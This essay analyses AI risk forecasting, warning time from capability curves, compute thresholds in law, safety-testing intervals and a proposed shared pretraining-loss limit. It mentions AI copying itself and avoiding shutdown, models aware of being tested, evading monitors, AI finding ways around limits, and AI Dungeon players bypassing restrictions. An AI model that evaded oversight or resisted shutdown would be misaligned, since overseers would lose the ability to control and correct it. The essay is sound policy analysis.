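In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving fast, and they think it may come to automate AI research. They expect its effects to be slowed mainly by the time people and organizations take to change how they work, rather than by limits in the models. The earlier dispute over emergent abilities would not have suggested this position for two of them. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. On this view, high scores can precede large effects by years, which gives society time to prepare. They consider societal resilience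 the most neglected defence.

### Whether beliefs about progress drive estimates of risk

If L and A mattered most in practice, people who expected fast progress would also be the most worried. The best evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median superforecaster there gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The experts also expected somewhat faster progress, so the two beliefs were linked at the group level.

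When the institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025, it found no relation between how accurate individual forecasters had been and how much long-term risk they expected. Accuracy over three years is therefore no evidence that a person's forecast for the century is right. But the short-term questions covered many subjects besides AI, so the result is only weak evidence about whether expecting faster AI progress makes people more worried.

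The institute's 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, had 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the subject for eight weeks to find the source of their disagreement. Neither group moved much. At the end, the concerned group's median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, though both groups gave about a 90% chance that very powerful AI would exist by then. Dividing each group's chance of catastrophe by 90% gives a C of roughly 22% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Dividing medians is crude, but by this estimate expected limits explain almost none of the disagreement.

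Participants also proposed events before 2030 that would change their minds. The most informative was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI and the concerned group 40%. So the groups disagreed about how fast powerful AI would change the world after someone had built it. Kapoor and colleagues disagree with people who expect an early catastrophe on the same question.

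The study included only 22 people, and the institute picked them because they disagreed. A belief in limits may matter more among people with less settled views. It does matter over shorter periods, since hardly anyone who gives a 90% probability for 2100 would give the same probability for 2030.

### Why suddenness matters separately

Two people can agree that AI will reach a dangerous ability in 2030 and still disagree about whether anyone will notice it coming, which depends on how steeply the ability rises. The amount of warning affects C, because a company or government with a year's notice can prepare in ways that it can't with a week's.

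The S-curve used to forecast test scores gives a rough estimate of how much warning a developer would have. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it completes some task half the time, and its developer becomes alarmed at 10%. Getting from 10% to 50% takes about 8 times more compute on the steep curve from the earlier example, and about 57 times more on the gradual one. If compute, including gains from better methods, grows tenfold a year, the developer has 10.5 months of warning in the first case and 21 in the second. Testing only every six months could lose up to six months of that warning. Doubling the pace of progress halves the warning even if the curve stays the same, so it matters whether OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and Denain found for 2026 or returns to the earlier, slower rate.

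These figures hold only if someone has written the right test. Without one, there is no warning of a new ability, even if it improves gradually. Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022 that abrupt gains make it hard to assure anyone that a model is safe, and that some abilities stay unknown until a user happens to ask for them. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had adapted GPT-3 to role-playing. Players soon found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything, which gave them access to the whole model.

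If present methods stall and a new architecture later removes the obstacle, companies will already have the chips, data and money to scale it up at once, but nobody will have scaling curves to predict what it can do. A person who agrees with LeCun that language models will hit a limit should therefore expect advanced AI to arrive later, and perhaps more suddenly.

### Compute thresholds in law

Laws that apply only above a certain amount of training compute rely on ability following compute fairly closely. Legislators like compute as a measure because developers know it before training starts, whereas they learn a model's abilities only afterwards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, sets the threshold at 10^26.

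A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. He also wants rules to consider a model's abilities and how much AI is speeding up research.

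Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, which is below both thresholds. Lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of such progress.

International agreements would have the same difficulty on a larger scale, because many proposals rely on inspectors monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and worries about a proposal called Plan A. The plan would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, inspectors would have to watch many more clusters. Vladimir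 Nesov replied that Anthropic's figure covers only "most" of its models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have taken more operations.

### Tests at fixed intervals

In their policies, companies mostly avoid predicting what a model will be able to do. They instead make if-then commitments, promising to take certain precautions if a model turns out to have a certain ability. Sixteen companies made commitments of this general kind at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, notes that the approach suits people with very different beliefs about progress, because the precautions apply only once a model has the specified ability. Someone who expects progress to stop before that point can sign without expecting to have to take the precautions. The approach does require accurate tests of what a model can do.

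An AI developer has to name the dangerous abilities before testing for them. A typical example, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To test for this ability, the developer might have novices go through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

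Predictability also matters when the company decides how often to test. Early policies set the interval in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed for every sixfold increase. On the steep curve, an ability at 10% in one test would reach 19% by the next under a twofold interval, 33% under a fourfold one and 44% under a sixfold one.

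GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A developer who tested at every fourfold increase in parameters would have had only one measurement between those sizes, at about 52 billion. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test after a set number of months, which matters for models like o3, whose gains came with almost no change in pretraining.

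A newer problem is that the tests have become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk can't exceed some level. Failing a test much easier than building a weapon is good evidence for such a bound, but once a model passes every available test, the tests no longer support one. The post suggests, as one remedy, using unsolved problems such as the open problems in FrontierMath. These are hard enough, but they give little warning, because a model gets no score on a problem until it solves it.

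### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki wants companies to stop scaling at agreed points, before they know what further scaling would produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he wrote in a September 2026 essay that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November he proposed common limits, set by pretraining loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

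He does not claim to know which abilities will appear between 0.70 and 0.68, and he sees that as a reason for the limit. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and more often aware that someone is testing them. Under the proposal, a company that can't predict a model's abilities can still predict its loss and wait.

Kaplan welcomes the idea of a limit but doubts that loss is an adequate measure for it, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). He argues that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit based on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also make their loss look worse while barely weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic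 has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

To illustrate the second objection, suppose a model gave 5% of its probability to nonsense at every token. Its loss would rise by 0.051, which is nearly a year's progress at OpenAI's average rate since GPT-3.5. A model at 0.69 would then measure 0.74 and meet a minimum of 0.70, and its developer could discard the nonsense whenever anyone used it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors with access to the training code and data would catch crude tricks, but that honest changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, could be hard to judge.

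Companies would also have to measure loss in the same way. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well but the second splits it into 25% more tokens, their losses per token might be 0.80 and 0.64, and a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes removes the difference. OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment was easy and that they had not made a specific proposal.

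Ivanov found that open-weight models improved by 13.3 index points a year overall and by 6.9 at a fixed loss. If the leading companies' models improved at the same rates, a limit that held loss fixed would stretch the time needed for a 20-point gain from 1.5 years to 2.9, roughly doubling the warning time. But Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit.

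Larsen and colleagues also worry about what happens when the limit ends. Companies would keep inventing better training methods during the wait, as Lorica also points out, and could then use them all at once. If methods became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would jump ninefold after a two-year wait, with little chance to test anything in between. The unused methods could also leak or be stolen, and reach a developer that had never agreed to wait. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit, because even a temporary delay gives more time and companies could amend a first standard later. They would like it much more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, prefers to cap compute or delay the use of new models.

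Kaplan suggests that companies track three things besides loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish figures on the third, on how well people oversee AI agents, and on how the company divides its compute. Kaplan thinks such measures would fit a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for a time after training a frontier model before using it to develop a stronger one.

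Tests for dangerous abilities measure the danger more directly than loss does, but a company can run them only after it has trained the model. It can forecast the loss before training and cancel the run if the loss is expected to cross a threshold. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model already exists, and the company can only restrict who uses it and for what.
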